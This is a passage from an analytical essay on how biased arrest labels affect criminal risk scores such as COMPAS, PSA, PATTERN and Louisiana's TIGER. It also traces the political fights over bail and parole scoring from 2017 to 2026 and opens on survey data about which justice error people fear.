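Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova calculated how much more often police would have to miss white reoffenders than Black ones to overturn the findings about COMPAS. They supposed that some white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended, and recalculated each fairness measure as the number of these undetected reoffenders grew. For simplicity, they assumed that police caught every Black reoffender. Their figure therefore represents the additional share of white reoffenders whom police missed, compared with Black reoffenders.

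Fogliato and colleagues found that 20 hidden recidivists (people who reoffended but were not rearrested) among more than 2,000 white defendants could make COMPAS fail one standard test of calibration. That is the worst case, in which all 20 had a score of 8, where white and Black rearrest rates already differed most. When they limited how many could share a score, the number rose only to 30. On a second test, hidden recidivists amounting to 7% of white defendants were enough to make COMPAS fail, whatever their scores. At that level, police would have been about 85% as likely to catch a white reoffender as a Black one, a modest difference. COMPAS would then have been underestimating the risk of white defendants relative to Black defendants with the same score.

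They also tested a common defense of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates reflected unequal rates of reoffending. If so, the disparities should shrink once the two groups reoffend equally often. The white rate would match the Black rate of 51% if another 12% of white defendants, about 294 people, had reoffended without being rearrested. If COMPAS had flagged these people as often as it flagged white defendants who were rearrested, the white false positive rate would fall from 23% to about 16%, further below the Black rate of 45%. If it had flagged them only as often as white defendants who were not rearrested, the white false negative rate would rise from 48% to about 54%, further above the Black rate of 28%. The false positive gap grows if COMPAS flagged more than about 23% of these people, and the false negative gap grows if it flagged fewer than about 52%, so at least one gap always grows,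 and both grow between those two rates.

This is a strong reply to anyone who treats calibration as proof that COMPAS was fair, but it isn't evidence that 294 hidden white recidivists existed. The same method can also weaken a finding of bias against white offenders. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, Fogliato and colleagues built a tool that appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. That appearance would disappear if about 1,000 of the 31,607 white offenders were hidden recidivists, which would require only 6.9% of white reoffenders to have escaped arrest. An official who used arrest data to correct the apparent bias would have lowered white offenders' scores relative to Black offenders' scores, perhaps only because of uneven policing.

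### Drug arrests and arrests for violence

How much detection differs by race depends on the offense. A drug sale has no victim to call the police, so an arrest usually depends on where officers are looking. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of drug dealing in Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black dealers than for white ones. They also cite a rare case in which researchers could observe the offense itself. The researchers used the movement of mobile phones to measure how fast people drove, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighborhoods after accounting for actual speeding.

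Drug enforcement also changes over time. According to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America*, the drug arrest rate in 2024 was about half the 2019 rate. If drug use stayed the same, a tool built on 2019 arrests would now predict far too many rearrests, and a county's recidivism rate could fall sharply without any change in behavior.

Researchers who worried about drug arrests often turned, with good reason, to arrests for violence as a safer label. Victims' descriptions of violent offenders roughly match the racial makeup of the people police arrest, and officers have less discretion over arrests for robbery than for marijuana possession. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this assumption with police reports from 16 states between 2007 and 2016. They calculated how often police made an arrest in nearly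 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender whom police had recorded as Black or white.

| Offense | Arrest when the offender was white | Arrest when the offender was Black |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. Most of the difference came from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders. Detroit had the same effect on Michigan's figures.

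Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police departments may put less effort into solving assaults and robberies when the victims are Black, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Some of the difference may also come from record-keeping, since a department that does not record unsolved assaults will appear to solve most of them. The data cannot settle which of these explanations is right, and they do not cover unreported crimes or identify arrests of the wrong person.

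A tool trained on rearrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk of violence from people in Memphis, who are disproportionately Black. It would also underestimate the risk from rapists, because police arrest so few of them. Correcting the labels for drug offenses would tend to raise white defendants' scores relative to Black defendants' scores, while correcting them for assault and robbery could do the opposite. Claims that arrest data are racially biased therefore need to specify the type of offense.

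### Estimating the effect on real tools

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how much differential detection affects tools that courts and probation officers use. They used the records of 10,000 people arrested in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, to calculate each person's score on four of these tools. First they compared Black and white people of similar age and the same sex who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offense. Then they added simulated crimes to each record and compared people with similar numbers of crimes.

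The simulation starts by estimating how many crimes a group has committed, dividing its number of arrests by its arrest rate. Zilka and colleagues estimated arrest rates from two national surveys, one that asks people about their own drug use and drunk driving, and one that asks victims about other crimes. Suppose police make an arrest for 2% of drug offenses by Black men and 1% of those by white men. Two arrests then imply about 100 offenses by a Black man and 200 by a white man. Comparing people by arrests treats these two men as alike, while comparing them by crimes pairs the Black man with a white man who has only one arrest. The tool gives the Black man in that second pair a higher score because it counts arrests.

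| Instrument | Black–white gap, similar arrests | Black–white gap, similar simulated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 points | 10.7 points |

The gaps are percentages of each tool's full range. They stayed fairly stable when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions about who had committed the undetected crimes. The exception was the results for Hispanic people, probably because the victim survey had too few Hispanic offenders to estimate a separate arrest rate for them.

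These estimates suggest that a comparison based on arrests can hide a large disparity, but their exact sizes deserve less confidence. For the headline figures, Zilka and colleagues assumed that people with an arrest record committed all the undetected crime, and they applied national arrest rates to a single Texas county. They also tested a larger racial difference in arrest rates than they had estimated, but not a smaller one. Much of the simulated crime is drug use, which police seldom detect. Two people with the same simulated record may therefore have the same habits without being equally dangerous, and a judge deciding whether to release someone may not care how often that person uses marijuana. Zilka and colleagues think that drug and drunk-driving arrests explain why the Public Safety Assessment's general score had a larger gap than its violence score.

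Few other studies offer comparable figures. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed the research in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment* and found that most tests of bias in these tools still treat arrest as an unbiased measure of crime. They found many studies of whether arrests misrepresent offending by race, but very few that tried to measure how much bias this creates in the scores. Other recent work has concentrated on theory and methods. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), for example, set out criteria for deciding when a proxy label is biased and tried them on synthetic health insurance data. A county could use such criteria to identify what it needs to know about detection, but it would still have to collect that information.

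### When more information makes a prediction worse

A county that cannot correct its labels can still choose which facts to give the tool. The usual advice is to include everything available, since a fact that does not help should do no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel showed that this can fail when the label is a proxy. Adding a fact to a tool trained on the proxy changes its average squared error in predicting the *true* outcome by

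S − 2C

*S* is a variance that measures how much the new fact spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look alike. *C* is a covariance that measures how closely those changes in the predictions follow what the people actually go on to do. The new fact improves the tool only if *C* is more than half of *S*.

In the example of the two groups of 1,000, the tool predicts 20% for everyone when it doesn't know a person's group. When it does, it predicts 24% for one group and 16% for the other, so each prediction moves by 0.04 and *S* is 0.04 squared, or 0.0016. But the groups reoffend equally often, so *C* is zero. The tool's squared error therefore rises by 0.0016 for predicting crime and falls by the same amount for predicting arrests. A developer who checks the tool only against arrests will see an improvement and keep group membership as an input.

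A person's past arrests can make the problem worse. Suppose police make an arrest for one in five offenses in one neighborhood and one in ten in another, and a man from each has two past arrests. The first man has probably committed about 10 offenses, and the second about 20. People with unusually high or low rates of offending tend to move toward the average, so suppose they go on to commit 12 and 17 more. The first man can expect 2.4 new arrests and the second 1.7. If the tool uses their neighborhoods as an input, it will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, even though he commits fewer offenses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues therefore advise leaving out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more recorded outcomes but fewer true ones, or the reverse.

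Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They trained two models to predict rearrest. One used a person's age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest had happened in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model was better if people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. The fuller model was better if they offended sufficiently more. The experiment therefore shows what a county would have to believe to leave out location, but it can't show whether that belief is true.

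Their medical example provides firmer evidence because the true outcome was available. Hospitals were choosing patients for an extra-care program by their predicted costs. White patients tended to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients, who had less access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model on 150 facts about each patient and a second on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. They checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every program size, the second model identified more of these patients and selected more Black patients.

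### Whose crimes are missing

Critics on the left usually presented biased arrest data as a reason to distrust high scores for Black defendants. Part of their argument is that some records are false, but the best-supported version, about drugs, depends on offenses missing from the records, as did the older argument that police watched some groups more closely. If white people use drugs as often as Black people but are arrested less often, the records omit a great many offenses by white people. Fogliato and colleagues' work on hidden recidivists and Zilka and colleagues' simulations of crime both quantify that claim. Anyone who accepts it also accepts that official records badly understate crime, the premise that people on the right are expected to prefer.

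The evidence on violence leads to another argument about missed cases, one that has long had support on the left. If police in Memphis fail to solve assaults because they take Black victims less seriously, the missing arrest records are an injustice to those victims. But the people who escape arrest for these assaults are also mostly Black, so correcting the label on behalf of Black victims may mean higher risk scores for Black defendants.

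This weakens the idea that politics determines which label error a person fears. It fits better with the 1930s, when writers seemed to stress whichever error was relevant to the institution they were judging. Political disagreement is clearer in the choice of remedy. If police overlook drug use in white neighborhoods, a city can make more arrests there or stop using drug arrests to decide who stays in jail. Either would reduce the distortion, but people who agree about the missing offenses can still disagree about which to choose.

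In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Mayson argued that critics of these tools were objecting to the wrong thing. All prediction projects the past into the future, so if police arrested Black people more often in the past, any method of predicting arrest will project the same pattern. Removing facts associated with race, or adjusting the scores to be equal, does not change that. Nor does returning the decision to judges, who learned what a risky defendant looks like from the same arrests. Mayson's point about judges is a good answer to anyone who would abolish the tools but still have judges predict risk. But better labels can remove a disparity that unequal detection created, as in the example of the two groups, though not one that reflects real differences in crime.

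### Comparing the size of the two errors

Either a missed crime or a mistaken arrest can make a label wrong, but for individual crimes, missed cases are far more common. The table combines the share of victims who said in 2024 that police knew about the crime, from the Bureau of Justice Statistics, with the share of recorded incidents that ended in arrest in the 16 states that Fogliato and colleagues studied. These arrest rates differ from the earlier ones because they are not split by race and cover every recorded incident, including those with several victims or offenders.

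| Offense | Reported to police | Arrest, once recorded | Implied share of all offenses with an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 50% | about 35% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Robbery | 73% | 24% | about 18% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 24% | 24% | about 6% |

The last column is a rough guide because it multiplies figures from different years and places, and the survey's category of sexual assault is wider than the police category of rape. The reporting rates are also less certain than usual. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that the survey used a smaller sample that year and that only about 49% of the people selected answered. *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey* (2025) reports that the share of violent crime reported to police, excluding simple assault, jumped from around half to over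 60% in one year. Some of that jump may be chance. But even if victims had reported every robbery, three-quarters of robberies would still have ended without an arrest.

Police records of property crime are even less complete. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates 13.1 million property victimizations in 2024. If police identify a suspect in about one in twenty, as the national reporting and clearance rates suggest, they have no suspect on file for more than 12 million of those crimes.

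False arrests are harder to count. The best available starting point is the number of arrests that end without a conviction. According to the National Academies, police arrested 708 of every 1,000 people within five years of their release from prison in 2012, and 164 of those 708 had no new conviction. If all 164 were innocent and everyone convicted was guilty, 23% of the people recorded as rearrested would have been falsely arrested. The real share is probably lower, because prosecutors drop cases against guilty people and state files lack the outcome of many arrests, though wrongful convictions would raise it.

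The same figures also limit missed cases. At most 292 of the 1,000 people can have reoffended without appearing in the records, because the rest were arrested. Even if all 164 unconvicted people were innocent, missed cases would outnumber arrests of innocent people if more than 56% of the 292 had committed a crime. If half of the 164 were innocent, the threshold would be 28%. Missed cases may well be more common here too, but by a much smaller margin than for individual crimes, because a person who offends often is likely to be arrested eventually. More cases can be missed over a shorter period. In the corrected Broward data, 638 of every 1,000 defendants had no new arrest within two years.

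The balance also depends on what the court wants to predict. Hidden offenders will greatly outnumber people with false arrests if any drug use counts as reoffending, but if only serious violence counts, there are far fewer offenders to miss and false records make up more of the file. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 defendants commit a violent crime, and that police catch 20 of them and wrongly arrest 1% of the other 950. Police then miss 30 offenders and create about 10 false records. Although missed offenders are still more common, about a third of the roughly 30 people recorded as violent committed no violent crime.

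## Bail and parole scores opposed from both sides, 2017 to 2026

Judges, voters and legislators were deciding how much weight to give risk scores when choosing who leaves jail or prison, while researchers argued over COMPAS. Opponents of the scores had different complaints. Suppose a county jails every defendant whose estimated chance of rearrest before trial is above 20%. Some critics object to the label, because an arrest is a poor measure of crime. Others object to the threshold, because they think 20% is too small a risk to justify jail, or too large a risk for the public to bear. Still others object to jailing anyone over a crime that has not happened, however good the forecast. A better record of crime might satisfy the critics of the label, but not those who oppose jailing people on a prediction. Campaigners often combined these complaints, which makes it hard to tell what change would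 have satisfied them.

### The New Jersey lawsuit

Under money bail, a defendant leaves jail by depositing money that the court can keep if he does not return, or by paying a company to guarantee the sum. New Jersey stopped using money bail almost entirely in January 2017. Judges there now see a report from the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, a scoring tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. Decker writes in *Third Circuit Weighs In on Strict Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the PSA helps courts assess the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Those forecasts use recorded absences from court and new arrests as labels.

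June Rodgers sued the foundation after her son's murder. A state court had released the man accused of killing him days before the murder. New Jersey makes manufacturers pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not careless, and Rodgers argued that the PSA was defective.

In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Judge Krause (2020) ruled for a federal appeals court that the PSA is not a product under the product liability statute. The foundation did not distribute it commercially, and a formula for estimating risk is information, not a physical object like a tire or a power tool. Rodgers argued that the tool's defects made the whole release system unsafe, but Krause answered that the statute covers only defective products. The trial judge had also found that Rodgers had not plausibly shown that the PSA caused her son's death. The appeals court did not need to consider that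 finding, and the case ended without a ruling on the quality of the score.

Rodgers was in effect complaining of a false negative. Her complaint did not depend on a label error, since a murder that leads to an arrest is on file. But one murder cannot show that a tool is bad. If one in 1,000 low-scoring defendants commits a serious violent crime before trial, a state that releases 40,000 of them should expect about 40 such crimes even if every score is accurate. The foundation could make the same argument after any killing, however poor its tool was, so judging the tool requires the results for everyone it scored. New Jersey could also have reduced the risk by lowering its threshold for detention, but it would then have jailed more people who would have harmed nobody.

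A bail insurer also challenged the New Jersey system. The insurer and a defendant argued that the Constitution entitled the defendant to the option of money bail, and the same appeals court rejected their challenge in 2018. An insurer that wants to keep selling bail bonds has a reason to oppose the PSA whether the tool overestimates or underestimates risk.

### Reformers turn against the scores

In July 2018 more than 100 organizations signed a statement of civil rights concerns about pretrial scores. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' announcement, *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, describes the statement as a warning against adopting the scores instead of ending money bail. Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018) reports that the signers also objected to the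 data, partly because records of past failures to appear in court may be inaccurate.

The signers thought courts should not use the tools, but they set conditions for places that did. They said that a tool should never recommend detention, and that a judge should jail someone only after a hearing at which the defense could contest the evidence. These conditions have little to do with errors in arrest records. A tool that may recommend release but never detention has, in practice, a threshold that nobody can exceed, and the signers would presumably have wanted that even if every arrest on file were correct. Rodgers and the civil rights groups both attacked pretrial scores, but a court that tried to satisfy one would have given the other more reason to complain.

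In 2017 several national associations of public defenders endorsed pretrial scores. The National Association for Public Defense's *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* starts from the legal presumption that people should be free before trial, and quotes the Supreme Court: "liberty is the norm." Many of the defenders' clients were in jail because they could not pay bail, and a score that rated most of them low-risk would give a judge a reason to release them, though defenders have as much reason as anyone to worry about false positives. The defenders were comparing the scores with money bail, while many of the 2018 signers were comparing them with a system that would jail very few people before trial.

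Researchers made the clearest objection to the labels. In 2019, 27 of them, from universities including MIT, Harvard and Princeton, signed a statement arguing that pretrial tools do not accurately measure the risks that judges must consider by law, because many define flight and danger too broadly (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). A defendant whose babysitter cancelled and one who leaves the country can both be recorded as failing to appear in court, but it is a mistake to read the first absence as flight. The researchers also argued that no available tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. Better definitions would help with flight, but they would do little about violence if it is too rare to predict well, as it was in the California parole studies of the 1970s.

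Old data can also make predictions wrong, even when every label is correct. If a court starts sending text reminders and the share of people who miss a hearing falls from 20% to 12%, a tool built on the earlier files will still predict 20%. Critics called these "zombie predictions." A court can fix them by rebuilding the tool on new data, so they are not a reason to abolish it.

The Pretrial Justice Institute promoted risk scores for years as a replacement for money bail, but in 2020 it reversed its position and called for abolishing the scores. It argued that the tools, whatever their science or age, were "derived from data reflecting structural racism and institutional inequity." This objection is about the data, but abolition addresses more than the data. A court that distrusted drug arrests could leave them out of the label and keep the score. Without a score, the judge would still read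 the same arrest record, as Mayson pointed out about COMPAS. The case for abolition is strongest when the law also strictly limits whom a judge may detain, because fewer decisions then depend on anyone's forecast.

### California votes on Proposition 25

Governor Jerry Brown signed a law in 2018 to replace money bail in California, but the bail industry gathered enough signatures to suspend it and force a referendum, Proposition 25, in November 2020. Voters rejected the law. KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* describes how it would have worked. Jails would have automatically released most people arrested for misdemeanors and held people accused of violent crimes. People accused of less serious felonies could have argued for release before a judge, who would have had a risk score as advice. The scores would have estimated a person's chance of missing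 trial or being arrested again, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), an announcement by a privacy group that had studied such tools.

About 56% of voters rejected the law. California Globe's *Proposition 25 Fails At Polls* (2020) lists the bail industry, the California Peace Officers' Association, the NAACP and Human Rights Watch among its opponents. The article notes that some of these groups had been on opposite sides during the George Floyd protests a few months earlier.

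Human Rights Watch (2020) argued for a no vote partly because it considered the tools racially biased, which is an objection to the data. It also objected that judges would get "nearly unlimited discretion to incarcerate" and that probation departments would gain money and power. More accurate labels would not have resolved either of these last two complaints. Robert Hertzberg, the state senator who had sponsored the law, replied that an expert on bias would sit on the panel that validated the tools, and that judges would use a score only as an aid. CapRadio reports that these safeguards did not win over progressive advocates. The second safeguard was unlikely to reassure Human Rights Watch, since a judge who need not follow the score has more discretion.

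The left was split. HuffPost reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's Southern California branch condemned "racist algorithms" while its Northern California branch stayed neutral. Piedmont Exedra's *What the failure of Prop. 25 means for racial justice in California* (2020) says that the law's civil rights opponents were a small but vocal group, and that its supporters had promoted it as the legislature's best plan for advancing racial justice.

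Opponents on the right also had more than one reason. *Current Status of Risk Assessments* (2021), a post on a bail trade blog, attributes conservative opposition to concern about community safety. VentureBeat's *Californians reject Prop 25 push to replace cash bail with algorithms* reports that the state Republican Party objected to the cost, which has nothing to do with either error. The bail companies were trying to protect their business. The blog post also says that voters wanted to keep money bail and did not want an algorithm deciding who stayed in jail. This claim is uncertain because the post's author had an interest in the result and a yes-or-no vote does not record anyone's reasons.

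The opponents had incompatible goals. The bail industry and law enforcement groups argued for reforming the existing system. After the vote, Human Rights Watch kept campaigning to end money bail without using risk scores or increasing jail or probation. Because a no vote restored the existing law, the bail industry got most of what it wanted on election night, while civil rights groups still had to win a new law.

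Opponents of money bail won a partial victory in March 2021, when the California Supreme Court ruled in *Humphrey* that judges may not keep a person in jail solely because he cannot afford bail. A judge must consider what the defendant can pay and whether a less restrictive condition would be enough. California still kept both money bail and the scores, although Human Rights Watch had opposed both. Money bail remained legal within the limit set by *Humphrey*, and counties could continue to use the scores because the defeat of Proposition 25, which would have made them mandatory statewide, did not ban them.

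The alliance that ended federal parole in 1984 also introduced a new system, and others later filled in the details. The opponents in California only had to block a new system, so they never had to agree on a replacement.

### Federal pressure against cashless bail

Since August 2025 the federal government has attacked bail reform for releasing too many people. President Trump signed two orders that month. In one, he told the attorney general to list the states and localities that had largely ended cash bail for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety, and told agencies to identify federal money those places could lose. In the other, he told federal officials to hold people arrested in Washington, D.C., in federal custody, and to seek federal charges and detention, wherever the law allowed. The city has long released most defendants without requiring money. In November 2025 the House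 of Representatives passed a bill that would require detention or cash bail there for a range of offenses.

The complaint behind these measures is about false negatives, and a better label would not address it. It is also an odd argument for cash bail, which releases people according to whether they can pay. If a judge sets bail at $10,000 for two equally dangerous men, the one who can raise the money goes home. A government worried only about dangerous releases would do better to let judges detain dangerous people, as New Jersey does, and would then need a way to predict who is dangerous.

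### PATTERN and early release from federal prison

Trump had earlier signed the First Step Act, which uses risk scores to let people out of prison sooner. It passed the Senate 87 to 12 and the House 358 to 36 in December 2018. *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, praises the act as a rare case of bipartisan agreement and treats a modern risk assessment system as essential to its success.

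Under the act, federal prisoners earn credits by completing approved programs. Prisoners rated minimum or low risk can use their credits to move earlier to home confinement, a halfway house or supervised release, but those rated medium or high risk generally cannot. The Justice Department built a tool called PATTERN to assign the ratings. Its general score predicts whether a person will be arrested or return to federal custody within three years of release, and a second score predicts an arrest for violence. The general score's label therefore mixes crimes with broken rules, as the parole tables of the 1920s did.

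All the votes against the act came from Republicans. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who led the Senate opposition, warned that it would free violent criminals, and wanted to bar people convicted of more kinds of crime from using the credits. That bar would apply regardless of a prisoner's PATTERN score. Critics also blamed the act for releases that had nothing to do with PATTERN. In October 2019 police in Providence, Rhode Island, accused a man of a fatal stabbing, and news reports stressed that the act had freed him. He had left prison that February under a separate provision that shortened old sentences for crack cocaine offenses, five months before the department published PATTERN.

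Critics on the left concentrated on race. *Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert 2020) examines PATTERN's racial disparities and the lack of a clear way for prisoners to challenge a rating. Cyphert also calls the department's main measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), a weak proxy. AUC is the probability that the tool will score a randomly chosen person who fails higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. It depends only on ranking, so it stays the same wherever the department draws the line between low and medium risk. It also doesn't show how many people with a given score stay out of trouble, which a prisoner just above that line needs to know.

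The Department of Justice changed the tool several times. After public comments, the department's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020) announced that the score would no longer count a prisoner's age at first arrest or conviction, or whether he had surrendered voluntarily, and would give credit for a period in prison without infractions. These changes made it easier for a prisoner to improve his score. The tool still used arrests and returns to custody as its label.

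NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners* summarizes NPR reporting that arithmetic errors and other flaws had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category. For its 2021 review, the Department of Justice had outside consultants correct discrepancies together with the prison bureau's researchers and build a new version of the tool. According to NCJA, the department said the new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the tool's racial problems.

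PATTERN still makes racial errors in both directions. The National Institute of Justice, the department's research arm, reports that some of the general scores overpredict failure for Black, Hispanic and Asian people, but that some of the violence scores underpredict for Black men and women and for Native American men, compared with white people. Correcting both errors would mean lowering some Black prisoners' general scores and raising their violence scores. Critics who want PATTERN to be fair to Black prisoners might welcome only the lower general scores, while critics who fear violence by released prisoners might welcome only the higher violence scores.

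These errors are measured against the recorded outcome, so the true errors could be larger or smaller. If police overlook more drug crime by white people, PATTERN overstates Black prisoners' relative risk of general reoffending by more than the review shows. If police solve fewer assaults in cities with many Black residents, PATTERN understates Black prisoners' risk of violence by more than the review shows. In its 2022 review, the Department of Justice said it was considering changing the definition of recidivism, the label PATTERN predicts, among other changes. The act requires a review every year, and the department hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the fourth, which it published in August 2024.

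In June 2025, two months before Trump's orders on cash bail, the Bureau of Prisons announced that it would move more eligible prisoners into home confinement under the First Step Act. A general fear of false negatives would have counted against home confinement as well as against ending cash bail. It may matter more that Trump had signed the First Step Act, while his political opponents ran most of the places that had ended cash bail.

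### Louisiana's TIGER score

Louisiana also built its parole score to help people leave prison. Researchers at Louisiana State University developed TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant and 15 years of data on more than 100,000 releases. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) credits it with helping to cut the prison population by almost a quarter. An older tool had rated most prisoners medium-risk, and so, according to one of TIGER's creators, almost no one got out. TIGER rated most prisoners low-risk. The state's main business lobby liked it because employers needed workers.

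LSU's article gives TIGER an accuracy rate of at least 80%, against 62% for the older tool, but does not explain how either figure was calculated. If TIGER's figure is the share of prisoners it classified correctly, it should be compared with the accuracy of a simple guess. When about 40% of released prisoners return to prison, a board that predicts success for everyone is right about 60% of the time.

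The label is also uncertain. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Recidivism in Adult Corrections* (2026) counts people as recidivists if they return to custody after a new felony conviction or after their supervision is revoked for a technical violation. If TIGER's creators used the same definition, its risk score partly predicts whether people will break supervision rules.

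In 2024 Louisiana used the score to restrict parole. Governor Jeff Landry, a Republican, had campaigned against early release. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)* (2024) records that the legislature ended parole for most people who committed their offense on or after August 1 of that year. A second law, which passed the House 72 to 31 according to Plural Policy's *SB 5* (2024), covered people already in prison. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), the board can grant ordinary parole only by a unanimous vote, and only to someone with a low-risk score. The bill's wording suggests that the low-risk condition had previously applied only when the board granted parole by a majority vote. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), prisoners must also have gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offense and completed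 any available pre-release program.

ProPublica and the local newsroom Verite News reported in April 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high risk scores, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. The board canceled at least 70 hearings because of the scores between August and mid-December 2024. One was for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was serving 20 years on drug charges. TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Past parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and decades earlier he had broken parole by drinking and staying out after curfew. In the 1920s, Wisconsin returned paroled men to prison for drinking, and the same kind of violation now helps determine whether Louisiana's board may hear a prisoner's case.

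Only some of the critics' objections to the law concerned the data. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia, pointed out that the score uses employment history and drug convictions, which count against poor people and Black people. Risk assessment experts objected that most of the facts behind the score are about the past and that none reflects a prisoner's efforts to reform, a weakness that Burgess's 1928 table largely shared. Some former board members objected to letting a score override the board's judgment. Keith Nordyke, who helped create TIGER, objected only to how the score was used. He had wanted prisons to give high-risk people more treatment and job training.

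The legislature could have met much of the practical complaint without changing TIGER, either by raising the threshold to bar only people with high scores or by letting the board hear everyone and treat the score as advice. Suppose 40 of every 100 prisoners in the moderate group would reoffend. A ban on the whole group prevents those 40 early releases but also keeps in prison the 60 people who would not reoffend. Without the ban, the board could try to identify those 60, though it might make mistakes.

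There is some evidence that the parole board used to choose reasonably well. Alonzo Allen had the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history, and the board paroled him unanimously in 2021. Nearly four years later he was working as a truck driver and had not violated parole. His is only one case, and is no better as proof than the murder in New Jersey. The department's 2025 table is more useful, and shows that 23.0% of people released by the board returned within five years, compared with 39.4% of everyone released. The board chose the people it thought safest, so the gap does not show that parole prevents crime. But the 23.0% includes returns for technical violations, so the share who went back with a new felony conviction may have been lower.

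The law's supporters gave different reasons for it. Landry said released prisoners came back "again and again," a complaint about false negatives. Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, told a committee that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release. But ProPublica found that the board's caseload had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, which makes McMath's reason unconvincing.

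In a later analysis, ProPublica compared Landry's first two years in office with the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% |

The number of people paroled fell by 673, and much of that fall came from the board holding fewer hearings. If the board had granted parole as often as before in its 714 hearings, it would have released about 343 people, so fewer hearings account for 515 of the lost paroles. That figure drops to about 278 if the lower grant rate is counted first. TIGER does not explain all of the missing hearings, because the disciplinary rule also tightened. The parole board's director, Francis Abbott, said that a 2017 reform had brought a temporary surge of eligible prisoners, and that those who remained were more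 likely to have committed violent or sexual crimes. Landry had also appointed five of the seven board members, which may help explain the lower grant rate.

*Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports that the legislature passed an $816.8 million corrections budget in June 2026, and cites a research group's forecast that the end of parole will double the prison population by 2034. ProPublica's earlier analysis found that the population had grown by only about 1,700 since Landry took office.

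Louisiana has since waived the score requirement for some prisoners facing deportation. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 208* (2025), the board may parole a prisoner for deportation if the governor and the local district attorney approve the hearing. The law excludes people serving time for sex offenses and the more serious violent crimes, but sets no risk-score condition. ProPublica reports that the board held such hearings in August 2025 without requiring a low score or three years of good conduct. A moderate score therefore rules out ordinary parole but not parole for deportation. Abbott defended the difference by saying that ordinary parole is for people who have shown they are ready to live under supervision in the community.

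## Survey evidence on who fears which error, 2015 to 2026

The advocates and officials who fought over parole and bail are a poor guide to what liberals and conservatives in general think, because they were few and many had a job or an institution to defend. Pollsters have asked thousands of ordinary people the simpler question of whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free. If politics determines which error people fear, most Democrats should say that convicting the innocent is worse, and most Republicans should say the opposite.

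### A nine-point gap between the parties

The title of *Blackstone's Ratio*, part of the libertarian Cato Institute's 2016 report on criminal justice, refers to the English jurist William Blackstone's 1765 statement that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The report drew on two national surveys, from November 2015 and June 2016, with 4,000 respondents in total. Cato asked Americans which would be worse: 20,000 innocent people in prison, or 20,000 guilty people not in prison. Overall, 60% said imprisoning the innocent was worse, including 64% of Democrats, 60% of independents and 55% of Republicans.

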